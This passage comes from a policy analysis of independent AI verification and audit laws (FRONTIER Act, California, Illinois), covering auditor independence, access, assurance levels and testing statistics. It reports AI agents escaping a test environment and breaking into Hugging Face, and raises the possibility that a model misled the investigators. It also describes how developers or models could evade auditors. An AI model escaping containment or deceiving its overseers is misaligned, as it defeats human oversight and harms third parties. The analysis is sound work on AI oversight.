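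The recent growth supports only part of this reply. METR and Vals AI have attracted far more money, but it came from donors, investors and ordinary customers, before the Illinois audits or any federal requirement had begun. The supply of verifiers evidently responds to money and attention, which a mandate could also provide. But there would be few clients. As a hypothetical example, if eight developers each paid $2 million for a yearly audit, the market would be worth $16 million a year, and four firms sharing it equally would receive $4 million each. That might pay for a modest team of specialists at each firm, but it would give a large firm little reason to reorganise around the work.

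The historical precedents also support the mandate less than its supporters suggest. The Malackowskis point to Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, and to the Chicago Board of Trade's grading of grain. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after an explosion at a brewery in 1865, and this association became the first TÜV inspection body. In all these cases, private parties built the institution because accidents or disputes were costing them money. The Malackowskis' other example, the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934, is a better precedent for creating demand by statute.

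More time may not produce agreed standards. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says results become less reliable as testers move from single models to systems of several agents. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether California should define an adequate AI audit.

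A deadline can also produce poor audits. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they do an assessment only to satisfy a legal requirement. An inexperienced firm could sell them a minimal audit, particularly in Illinois, where nobody checks the firm's competence beforehand.

On balance, the reply is convincing for compliance audits but much less so for adequacy assessments. Within 18 months, a competent accounting firm with a few technical experts could learn to compare test records with a written promise, but it couldn't settle how to estimate the chance that a model will cause an epidemic. The FRONTIER Act allows for this by starting the duty to retain an IVO only after the Under Secretary has licensed one. This makes the start of the whole scheme depend on the licensing decision. The Under Secretary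 could delay it for years by holding out for excellent applicants, or license weak ones to start quickly.

### Shortages and new developers

A shortage of verifiers could hinder competition. Established developers would sign long contracts with the best IVOs, and a newcomer might be unable to find any verifier with spare capacity.

Under the FRONTIER Act this would rarely affect a start-up, because only very large frontier developers need an IVO. The risk is greater for a company that has just grown into that tier. If it entered the tier on 1 March 2030, it would have until 30 May to retain an IVO. If no IVO could take it on until 30 September, it would be 123 days late and could face fines of up to $123 million, however many IVOs it had approached.

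The bill considers capacity only in setting when the duty starts, which depends on there being an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement". That could mean room for a single client, so the duty might apply to four other developers that no IVO could take on. Congress could fix this by suspending the duty for any company that could show that every licensed IVO had turned it down, with a temporary review by CAISI to stop companies from using the exception to avoid assessment.

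A shortage of compliance auditors would hurt smaller developers more than larger ones. Under the federal bill, a company that barely qualified as a large frontier developer would need an auditor every year, as would Google. Both would draw on the same few experts in frontier safety, and Google could pay more. Connecticut's limit of five IVOs in its voluntary pilot could have a similar effect. A small company that wanted a certificate to reassure hospitals might wait months behind larger clients and lose sales to a rival that already had one.

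These risks are a reason to license more verifiers and help new ones start, but a poor reason to lower the licensing standard. A new developer would gain little from a quick approval by an incompetent IVO if the Under Secretary revoked the IVO's licence a year later.

Section 7 of the bill would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report on the market every year. The GAO would count the licensed IVOs, assess whether they could meet demand, and identify barriers to entry. It would also evaluate how independent the IVOs were from the AI industry and recommend changes to law or policy.

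If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the GAO's first report would be due by 1 July 2028. If the first licence were issued on 1 June 2028, the GAO would have only a month of experience to describe. Congress would still have 11 months before developers had to retain IVOs. If only one body had a licence, that would be enough time to notice and perhaps extend the deadline. The second report might arrive a month after developers had to start retaining IVOs.

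The GAO could only recommend changes, and the study called for in section 7 covers only the market for licensed IVOs. The GAO would have no duty to find out whether there were enough compliance auditors, although large developers would need their first by 1 July 2028, the day the first report would be due.

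## Independence: who chooses, pays and can dismiss the verifier

A competent verifier may still go easy on a client that can replace it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, requires a very large developer to "retain" an IVO. In practice, the developer chooses one of the licensed organisations and pays it. The AI Frontiers essay describes this arrangement as typical of the state schemes too.

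Some evaluators already feel the pressure. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on both of the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." These evaluators worry partly about losing access, so one that charges nothing could feel the same pressure.

### Conditions of independence

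Independence consists of several conditions, and a verifier can meet some while failing others:

- **No ownership ties.** Neither side owns any part of the other, and the verifier's staff hold no shares in the developer. As Koivula and Tlaie point out, people who leave AI companies to become assessors often can't sell their shares for some time.
- **No pay that depends on results.** The fee is the same whether the findings are good or bad.
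- **No other business with the client.** A verifier that also sells the developer consulting could lose that work over a harsh report, the problem that Enron made famous.
- **Protection from dismissal.** The developer can't end the contract, or refuse to renew it, because it dislikes the findings.
- **Freedom to publish.** The verifier decides what its report contains, and the findings reach people outside the company.
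- **Limits on staff moves.** An assessor can't negotiate for a job at a company while assessing it, or judge work that they did there themselves.

The American laws are strongest on results-based pay and weakest on dismissal.

| Condition | FRONTIER Act: IVO | FRONTIER Act and Illinois: compliance auditor | California SB 813: IVO | California AB 1405: registered auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer chooses | No | No | No | No |
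| No ownership ties | Left to regulations | Yes | Partly: the IVO must manage financial ties | Yes, if the tie would impair independence |
| No results-based pay | Left to regulations | Yes | Yes | Only through the general rule on conflicts |
| No other business | Left to regulations | Unclear | Partly: no operational or management dependence | Yes, if the business would impair independence |
| Protection from dismissal | No | No | No | No |
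| Freedom to publish | Partly: the full report goes straight to the government | No: the developer publishes a redacted copy | No | No |
| Limits on staff moves | Left to regulations | Disclosure of conflicts only | No specific rule | During the audit only |

The text of the FRONTIER Act has stricter rules for the compliance auditor than for the IVO, although the IVO has the more important job. Section 4(c) bars shared financial interests and results-based pay for the auditor, but section 5, which covers the IVO, mentions neither. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest, reports on their funding sources, and self-audits of their staff and leaders. Those rules could be stricter than section 4(c) or much weaker.

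The Under Secretary would also have to decide what independence "from the artificial intelligence industry" means for an organisation that AI companies pay. A limit on the share of revenue from any one client would be difficult to apply. If five developers needed IVOs and a single IVO served them all for equal fees, each developer would still provide a fifth of the IVO's income from this work. An IVO with only one or two clients would depend on them much more, unless it also earned a lot from other industries.

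California's SB 813, in the signed text on GovBuddy, allows market-rate fees but requires an IVO to report to the state each year any change in its funding that bears on its independence. The software industry association BSA complained that the law sets few objective minimum qualifications and that its criteria, including the one on conflicts of interest, leave much undecided. The criticism is fair, because an agency could apply a phrase such as "managing potential conflicts" strictly or hardly at all.

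AB 1405 has firmer rules. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the state. A registered auditor may not seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit. An earlier version analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also barred such jobs for 12 months afterwards. The final digest omits that waiting period, so an auditor could seek a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

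The FRONTIER Act doesn't stop a developer from replacing its IVO. Suppose a developer called Marlow Systems pays $6 million a year to an IVO with total revenue of $12 million. The IVO tells Marlow to lower the threshold on its biology test. In December Marlow ends the contract and hires a more accommodating IVO the same day, so it is never without one. Marlow's next report to the government has to name its IVO, so the Under Secretary would learn of the change, but the bill doesn't require Marlow to give a reason. Competing IVOs would see that the dismissed IVO had lost half its income.

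The bill does more to protect the findings. The IVO sends its full report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress it by firing the IVO afterwards. The IVO may also refer violations of section 5 to the U.S. Attorney General. But it has no explicit right to publish anything itself, and the developer redacts the public copy. The researchers and evaluators who signed September's letter on standards want AI companies to use evaluators with full editorial control.

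Verifiers also depend on employees who will talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Protecting the IVO from dismissal wouldn't remove that fear, and the July bill has no whistleblower protections.

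### The Gujarat experiment

The best direct evidence on how to choose and pay a verifier comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to choose and pay an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

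The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed several things together:

- each factory received a randomly assigned auditor;
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to pay for proper measurements;
- independent technical staff revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditor's readings;
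- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously clustered just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. The auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful at the factories in the new one. This suggests that the old arrangement was corrupting auditors who were capable of honest work.

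The factories also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories under the old system. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. If emissions followed a bell curve, the average fall would move a typical factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The experiment achieved this modest reduction by reforming the audits, without changing the pollution limits.

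The lesson should apply to AI. A verifier that needs a client's approval to get more work has a reason to please the client, whether it is measuring smoke or testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge. Officials could also repeat many of the tests in a compliance audit if the developer keeps the exact version of the model that was tested. If an auditor reported 200 test results and 10 were false, officials who repeated 20 of the tests, chosen at random, would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one false result.

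Other features of the experiment are harder to copy. A smokestack reading is a number with a legal limit, so a second engineer can show the first was wrong. An adequacy assessment depends on estimates of benefits and risks, so two honest IVOs could disagree widely. A repeat assessment could expose skipped tests or invented evidence, but a different conclusion wouldn't by itself prove that either IVO was biased.

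The market is also much smaller. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, while the FRONTIER Act would probably require about five companies to retain IVOs. If only three IVOs had licences and two had conflicts with a particular developer, random assignment would always select the third. Gujarat's regulator could also shut down a factory or cut off its utilities. The July bill appears to let a developer refuse an IVO's recommendation except in an emergency, so more truthful reports might change a developer's behaviour less than a factory's.

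Every factory in the new system received all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. For example, random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements. This matters for AI policy because most proposals adopt only one or two of the changes.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The nonprofit evaluator METR investigated and published a report in August. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR takes no payment for its assessments, but the free credits leave open the question of its financial independence.

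The credits paid for an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read more than 70,000 messages that about 1,200 agents had exchanged. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. TNW concluded that OpenAI was the subject of the investigation, funded it and supplied the tool for it.

This description is accurate, but it makes the credits sound more like a fee than they were. METR could use them to run OpenAI's models but not to pay salaries, so they gave it little reason to flatter OpenAI. The more serious concern is that a company that supplies the credits could stop an investigation by refusing to provide more. This one took six days instead of the planned two. There is no sign that OpenAI refused, but without the credits METR would have had few ways to read so many messages that quickly.

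In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law calls this wider problem a "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to large amounts of computing can do the research needed to hold AI laboratories to account. The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO access to a developer's records, staff and systems, but it doesn't specify who would pay for the computing. Congress could require developers to provide a guaranteed amount that they couldn't withdraw, or give IVOs money to buy it at the normal price. An IVO could also use a different company's model as a check, but it would first need a way to do so without revealing the developer's secrets to a competitor.

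David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, also wrote that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall. The column argues that major Anthropic investors also fund many AI safety groups, but it cites no evidence that these investors influenced METR's findings. A tie to Anthropic could make METR too kind to Anthropic or too harsh on OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, but would be unlikely to make it lenient towards OpenAI.

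The Illinois Act wouldn't deal with that possibility, because its rule on financial interests covers only the auditor and its client. The FRONTIER Act is better suited to it, because its independence test covers the whole AI industry. The bill would also require an IVO to reveal its donors, so that officials could judge accusations like Sacks's on evidence.

### Assignment, pooled funding, fixed terms and repeat checks

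Under **government assignment**, the Under Secretary would choose an IVO for each developer, perhaps at random from those with the right skills and no conflicts of interest. The developer could object for specific reasons, such as poor security, but couldn't request a more lenient IVO. The European Union has already appointed a panel of 60 independent experts on general-purpose AI, TNW reports. The panel can alert the European Commission to a serious risk, which allows the Commission to use its investigative powers. Developers didn't choose the panel's members, though the panel doesn't regularly audit each company.

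If the government assigned IVOs to companies, the IVOs would depend on the government, which has its own interests. An Under Secretary could send a hostile IVO to a company that had angered the President, or a gentle one to a favoured company. Assigning IVOs at random would reduce this danger, but only if there were enough of them to choose from.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a **levy-funded pool** so that AI companies don't pay their assessors directly. Companies would pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent nonprofit, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie calculated that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million for the largest companies in 2025. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face penalties.

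Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for the same purpose. She compares AI audits with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding.

A voluntary pool has an obvious weakness, because companies could stop contributing after a harsh report. A compulsory levy would prevent this, and the FRONTIER Act already contains the beginnings of one. Section 4(k) requires large developers to pay fees that cover the cost of registering them with the government, and Congress could extend those fees to cover assessments. The 0.05% rate might be too low. A company that only just qualified as a very large developer would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI, and 0.05% of that is under $1.7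 million. (The bill counts more than capital spending, so the comparison is only approximate.)

With **fixed terms**, an IVO might serve one developer for three years and then have to leave. During that time the developer could remove it only with the Under Secretary's approval, for reasons such as a security breach. Koivula and Tlaie favour rotation because verifiers that stay too long can become dependent on a client. But a new IVO might need months to understand a company's systems, and with very few IVOs available, there may be no replacement.

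**Repeat checks** would need the least new law. The Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments, in section 5(h), refers to "a licensed IVO", not specifically the one the developer hired, so officials could apparently send a different one, although the bill doesn't say who would pay. They could check a few findings at random each year, as the researchers did in Gujarat, instead of waiting until they suspected something.

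In a market with five clients, protection from dismissal and random repeat checks seem more useful than random assignment. Both measures would work even with two or three IVOs, and they address the pressure on an IVO when it is greatest, after a finding that is unwelcome to the developer. A levy would strengthen both. Random assignment would become more valuable if there were more IVOs.

### The case for insurance and the case for competition

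The Institute for Law & AI, in the essay that AI Frontiers first published, agrees that developers shouldn't choose their own verifiers but proposes a different remedy, which is to require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer's safety would lose money when victims made claims, so insurers would have a strong reason to check carefully. The developer would still choose its insurer, but the insurer would decide what inspections it needed before offering cover.

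A blog post from the institute, LawAI, compares insuring AI developers with insuring houses against fire. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the houses next door, but the owner gains nothing from protecting them and so spends too little on safety. A company that insures the whole neighbourhood gains from every fire it prevents. An insurer covering several AI developers might likewise pay for safety research that would help them all.

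Insurance works less well for the largest disasters. Suppose an insurer provides $2 billion of cover and an AI-assisted attack causes $50 billion in damage. The insurer loses $2 billion, so it has no direct financial reason to care about the other $48 billion. It would also have to price cover for events that have never happened and whose probability experts can't agree on. Koivula and Tlaie, who also see a role for insurers, warn that AI risks, unlike car accidents, could affect the whole world at once. Insurance therefore seems more promising for frequent, moderate harm than for the catastrophes that the FRONTIER Act addresses.

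Defenders of a competitive market reply that competition makes verifiers improve. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* calls for a marketplace that "rewards rigor" and connects verifiers with customers who rely on their work. A verifier guaranteed clients by the government might have little reason to develop better tests. Developers may also be more open with an assessor they trust. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology makes a related point about compulsory assessments in general, saying they can make it harder for assessors to win the support they need to change a company.

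Defenders could add that the licensing rules already discourage leniency. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that passed an unsafe model could lose its licence and therefore all its clients, which should worry it more than losing a single client.

The argument from competition depends on who the customer is. A hospital buying certified software may reward a strict verifier, but under the FRONTIER Act the customer is the developer, which may prefer a lenient one. Outsiders would struggle to correct this because, as an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) complains, they cannot independently distinguish AI companies with excellent safety from those with mediocre practices. A verifier also risks losing its licence, but that threat is less immediate, because officials must first discover the mistake and act on it, while a developer can drop a verifier within weeks of a harsh report.

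Assignment could also be combined with competition on accuracy. The Under Secretary could give more work to the IVOs whose findings best matched the results of repeat checks, much as the Gujarat researchers paid auditors for accuracy. This would be easier for individual tests than for overall judgements of risk, which can't be checked against a correct answer.

### Capture of the whole system

A verifier could meet every condition of independence and still work within a system that the industry had shaped. This is usually called capture, which means that companies gain influence over the people or rules meant to restrain them. A September 2026 paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, co-written by Miranda Bogen, warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast. A regulatory moat is a rule that established companies can easily afford to follow but newcomers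 can't.

The paper also notes that the industry's own proposals for outside assessment mostly concern catastrophic risk, and so may miss harm to civil rights and liberties. Under the FRONTIER Act, even an honest IVO would have no duty to look for discrimination. Rules about fees or dismissal would not change that, because the gap comes from how the job is defined. Congress could have good reasons for starting with catastrophes, but it would be a mistake to treat a favourable report as approval of everything a company does.

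The argument that audits shield large companies from competition is weaker against the federal bill. According to the Townhall column, large companies can easily absorb the cost of audits, while start-ups cannot. But only very large developers would need an IVO under the bill, and even the compliance audit applies only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A company at that threshold would spend an average of about $333 million a year, so a $2 million audit would add 0.6% to a year's spending, which is noticeable but unlikely to keep anyone out of the market.

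AI companies could more plausibly capture the system by influencing its standards. The experts who know enough to advise the Under Secretary, or to sit on California's working groups, have often worked for AI companies or hope to. Excluding them all would leave the government with poor advice, so it would be more practical to publish their financial ties and make sure that no single company's former staff dominate a panel.

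### The IVO's immunity from lawsuits

Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act gives a licensed IVO immunity in lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, even if the IVO was careless or reckless. This immunity doesn't extend to the developer.

The only exception, for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, is very narrow. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that protects the makers of emergency vaccines and medicines. Under that definition, the IVO must have:

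- acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose;
- known that it had no legal or factual justification;
- disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

A victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. The victim couldn't demand the IVO's internal documents until the court had ruled on any early request to dismiss the case. An IVO that followed the bill's requirements and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

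Suppose an IVO skips half its cybersecurity tests and knowingly reports that it ran them all. The model then helps criminals disable a payment network, and businesses lose $3 billion, but nobody is hurt. The businesses could recover nothing from the IVO, even if they proved it had lied, because the exception doesn't cover financial loss.

One argument for immunity is that claims could be far larger than an IVO could pay. An IVO with $10 million in annual revenue would need all its revenue for a century to pay $1 billion in damages. Few small nonprofits would accept that risk, and insurers might refuse to cover it or charge more than the work was worth. The threat of a $1 billion claim also wouldn't make such an IVO much more careful than a $50 million one would, since either would bankrupt it.

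Hindsight is another problem. An IVO might correctly estimate that a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and approve it because the benefits far outweighed that risk. If the disaster happened anyway, a jury might struggle to believe that the IVO had done its job well.

Immunity could even make IVOs more independent. Without it, an IVO might ask the developer to promise to cover its legal costs, and would then depend on that developer for its survival as well as its fees.

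The case against immunity is that it removes one of the few pressures on an IVO that the developer doesn't control. A lenient IVO could keep its client happy, and if the client's AI caused harm, other people would bear the loss. The main remaining penalty would be losing its licence, but the Under Secretary who makes that decision may be reluctant to admit having licensed a bad verifier. Lawsuits also reveal internal documents that officials might never ask for.

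The arguments for immunity are convincing for honest mistakes but not for fraud. An IVO can take on difficult work without being protected when it lies, and the current exception is so narrow that it would rarely help victims. Congress could keep the immunity for ordinary carelessness but let victims sue, including for financial loss, when an IVO knowingly misreported its findings or recklessly ignored evidence. It could cap damages for recklessness at ten times the IVO's annual fee from the developer. For a $6 million annual fee, the cap would be $60 million, which is enough to make an IVO careful and might be small enough for an insurer to cover.

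## What a verifier must see, and how sure its findings can be

An honest verifier can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer shows it too little. The hypothetical Marlow Systems released a model that scored 52% on its biology test, below the 60% threshold in its safety plan. Suppose staff ran the test with the model's safeguards on. The model refused 60 of the 300 questions, and Marlow marked each refusal wrong. The model got 156 of the other 240 right, which is 65%. If it would have done as well on the questions it refused, its score without safeguards would have been above the threshold. Anyone who bypassed the safeguards, or stole the model's weights and removed the safeguards, could use that capability.

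Marlow's public report gives only the score, so readers couldn't discover this. A verifier would need to see the individual answers or repeat the test on a copy of the model without safeguards.

### What each kind of access can establish

| What the verifier sees | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What the developer has promised | Whether the developer kept its promises |
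| The released model | How the model and its safeguards respond to the verifier's requests | What the model could do without safeguards; anything about unreleased models |
| The model without safeguards | What the model is capable of | Whether the safeguards would stop an attacker |
| Internal test results | Which version staff tested, how, and with what result | Whether staff left out tests that went badly |
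| Training records | Which data and methods produced the model, and when engineers changed it | How the finished model behaves |
| Security systems | Who can copy the weights, and whether the controls work as described | Weaknesses that the verifier didn't find |
| Staff interviews | How managers reached decisions, and where the records are incomplete | Anything that staff don't know or are afraid to mention |

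These kinds of access are most useful together. If engineers had trained Marlow's model to refuse a verifier's exact questions, it would pass that verifier's test but might still answer the same questions if they were reworded. The training records could reveal this, but only to a verifier who had also seen the test.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use (the first two rows of the table). These sources rarely show the exact conditions of a test, whether the result holds outside them, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Developers that open their records usually negotiate a separate contract with each assessor and keep the terms private. They can also influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

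The researchers and evaluators who signed September's letter on standards want companies to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Recent voluntary arrangements come closer to this but still have gaps. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic has promised staff from the evaluator METR "employee-like access", except to categories such as the internal designs of its models, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. The story also reports that OpenAI redacted some of what METR could share from a pilot there.

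### The access clauses compared

The FRONTIER Act has separate access rules for the compliance auditor and the IVO. The auditor's rules resemble those in Illinois, while the IVO would have a stronger position.

| | Illinois auditor | Federal compliance auditor | Federal IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to | All materials reasonably necessary | Materials, records, staff, systems and other necessary information | The same, including for continuing monitoring |
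| Must access be timely? | Not stated | Yes | Yes, on request |
| On-site review | Developer may require it | Developer may require it | Not mentioned; security rules must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" |
| Keeping copies | Developer may forbid it | Developer may forbid it | IVO must keep supporting materials for at least five years |
| Duty to disclose limits on scope or access | None stated | None stated | Yes |

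Neither the U.S. House text nor the Illinois General Assembly text mentions a right to test a model without safeguards. A federal auditor or IVO could argue that such a model is one of the developer's "systems". An Illinois auditor would have to argue that it counts as "materials", which is harder. Under both texts, a developer can hand over an unreleased model for evaluation without first publishing a report on it, because providing a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it.

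The duty to keep materials would put an IVO in a stronger position than an auditor if the developer disputed a finding. If Marlow denied that its test log showed a failed run on 3 March, an auditor it had forbidden to copy the log would have little evidence for the finding. An IVO would have the materials supporting its report, and the Under Secretary or the U.S. Attorney General could ask to see them. But an IVO holding sensitive files from several developers would be an attractive target for thieves.

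The duty to disclose limits helps readers judge how far to trust a report. If Marlow let its IVO see summaries of the biology tests but not the answers, the IVO would have to say so. In Illinois the auditor must describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, so the report would mention the summaries. The Act doesn't expressly require the auditor to add that Marlow refused its request for the answers. A careful auditor would probably add this anyway, and the "generally accepted auditing standards" the Act cites may require it.

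Marlow would struggle to justify redacting such a statement. The federal bill allows redactions in the public version of an IVO's report only where they are reasonably necessary to protect things such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or personal privacy. Disclosing that a company withheld its test answers would not compromise any of these. Redacting the answers themselves would be easier to justify, since they might help somebody make a weapon. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. For the most dangerous tests, however, the people judging it would probably have to be officials or evaluators with similar access.

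### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 framework from the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, could help an accreditation body define a verifier's task. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have "deep, secure access to non-public information", so an expert who studied only a company's published safety plan would not be conducting an audit.

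The definition combines a compliance audit with much of an adequacy assessment, because the standards include industry best practice and regulation as well as the company's own policies. It also covers more kinds of harm than the American laws. Auditors would examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm.

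Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because testing one component can give a misleading picture of the risk. Marlow's released model might refuse every dangerous request while the copies its engineers use internally have access to the company's servers. An auditor who tested only the released model would get an accurate result but miss the larger problem of the internal copies' access.

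Since audits differ in how much they can prove, the framework grades them by AI Assurance Level (AAL).

| Level | Access and scope | Confidence | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company; mainly the properties of a particular system | Limited, because the auditor takes much on trust | The best of current practice; proposed as a baseline for frontier AI |
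| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements; risks across the company | Greater, but serious deception remains possible | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Greater still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | As for AAL-3, with access deep enough to detect deception | The auditor can rule out deception that would materially change the findings | Not yet feasible |

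The obstacle to the two highest levels is partly technical. To rule out deception, an auditor would need a way to confirm that the company's computers held no undisclosed models and that nobody had altered the records. Brundage and colleagues propose research and early trials to develop such methods.

Greater access also increases the risk of leaks. The framework suggests letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also suggests having an AI system summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive for the company to share directly. This would protect secrets, but the auditor would have to trust the AI system's output. METR faced a similar problem when it used an OpenAI model to read the messages of OpenAI's agents.

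Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Fathom helped write the framework, and all four organizations could gain work or influence if auditing became standard. Readers therefore have reason to be somewhat cautious about how much auditing it recommends. They have less reason to doubt its account of auditing's present limits, since these organizations have little to gain by understating what auditors can do. The paper says its contributors don't necessarily agree with every claim in it.

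### Where the required audits fall on the scale

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Illinois Act refers to these levels, so matching either one to a level is approximate. The match also concerns only how deeply the verifier can look, because both texts cover a narrower range of harm than the framework does.

**The Illinois audit** fits best at AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2. The auditor has to assess the company's internal controls, which means looking beyond a single model. But its only stated right is access to "materials", and it may depend on the developer to find and explain them.

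**The federal compliance audit** would provide enough access for AAL-2, because the auditor could question staff and inspect systems. But the auditor would use that access only to check whether the developer followed its own plan, which is a narrower purpose than the framework intends.

The IVO's assessment is the closest match to AAL-2, because it would look beyond the plan to how the company manages risk and continue between reports. Whatever Congress wrote into the bill, the assessment couldn't reach AAL-3 until the methods for that level exist.

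Suppose Marlow's staff run the biology test on 3 March, dislike the result and delete the test from the log. An Illinois auditor who read the log would not notice that anything was missing. The auditor could ask for records of what ran on Marlow's computers that day, but Marlow might supply a list it had prepared itself. A federal auditor or an IVO could inspect the computer system directly, find a four-hour job with no matching entry in the log, and ask the engineer who started it what it was. If Marlow had also altered the system's records and the engineer lied, even the IVO might miss the deleted test, and only an AAL-4 audit is meant to rule out that possibility.

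The kind of access a verifier has still makes a large practical difference. One person may be enough to hide a bad result from a verifier who only reads documents, but hiding it from a verifier who can inspect systems and interview staff takes several people who keep to the same story.

### Why a passed test proves less for a general-purpose model

A circuit breaker only has to cut off the current when it rises above a set level. An engineer can test it at that level, in heat and in cold, and expect the next thousand breakers from the same production line to behave nearly the same way. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of conditions to test. People ask it for recipes, legal advice and computer code, and a new request may produce behaviour that nobody tested.

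Some arithmetic shows how little a clean result can prove. Suppose a verifier picks 300 requests at random from those that users really make, and the model handles all of them safely. If the model failed on 1% of requests, it would pass such a test only about 5% of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The verifier can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. But a model that failed on 0.5% of requests would pass the test 22% of the time, and at ten million requests a day it would fail 50,000 times.

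Even this calculation is too optimistic for catastrophic risk, because it assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. An attacker may try hundreds of wordings until one gets past the safeguards, then use it repeatedly. A verifier can learn almost nothing from random sampling about how long that search would take.

A failed safety test is often stronger evidence than a passed one. If a verifier gets a model to give working instructions for a dangerous experiment, the model can do it, but if the verifier can't, a more skilled person with more time still might. A useful report would therefore record who tested the model, for how long and with what access, not only that it passed.

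No single specialist can test everything, and an evaluation team may need to cover fields such as privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, according to guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy & Technology that Jefferson Public Radio describes. They also want audits to examine the incentives inside a company. This would help with uses the verifier didn't test, because a company that rewards staff for finding faults will probably find more of them after the verifier has left.

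Developers also adjust a model and the software around it after an assessment, and users find new ways of using both. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate audit finding can therefore become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to list the conditions it depends on and to expire automatically when one no longer holds. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance at regular intervals, do extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatically monitor things that change daily.

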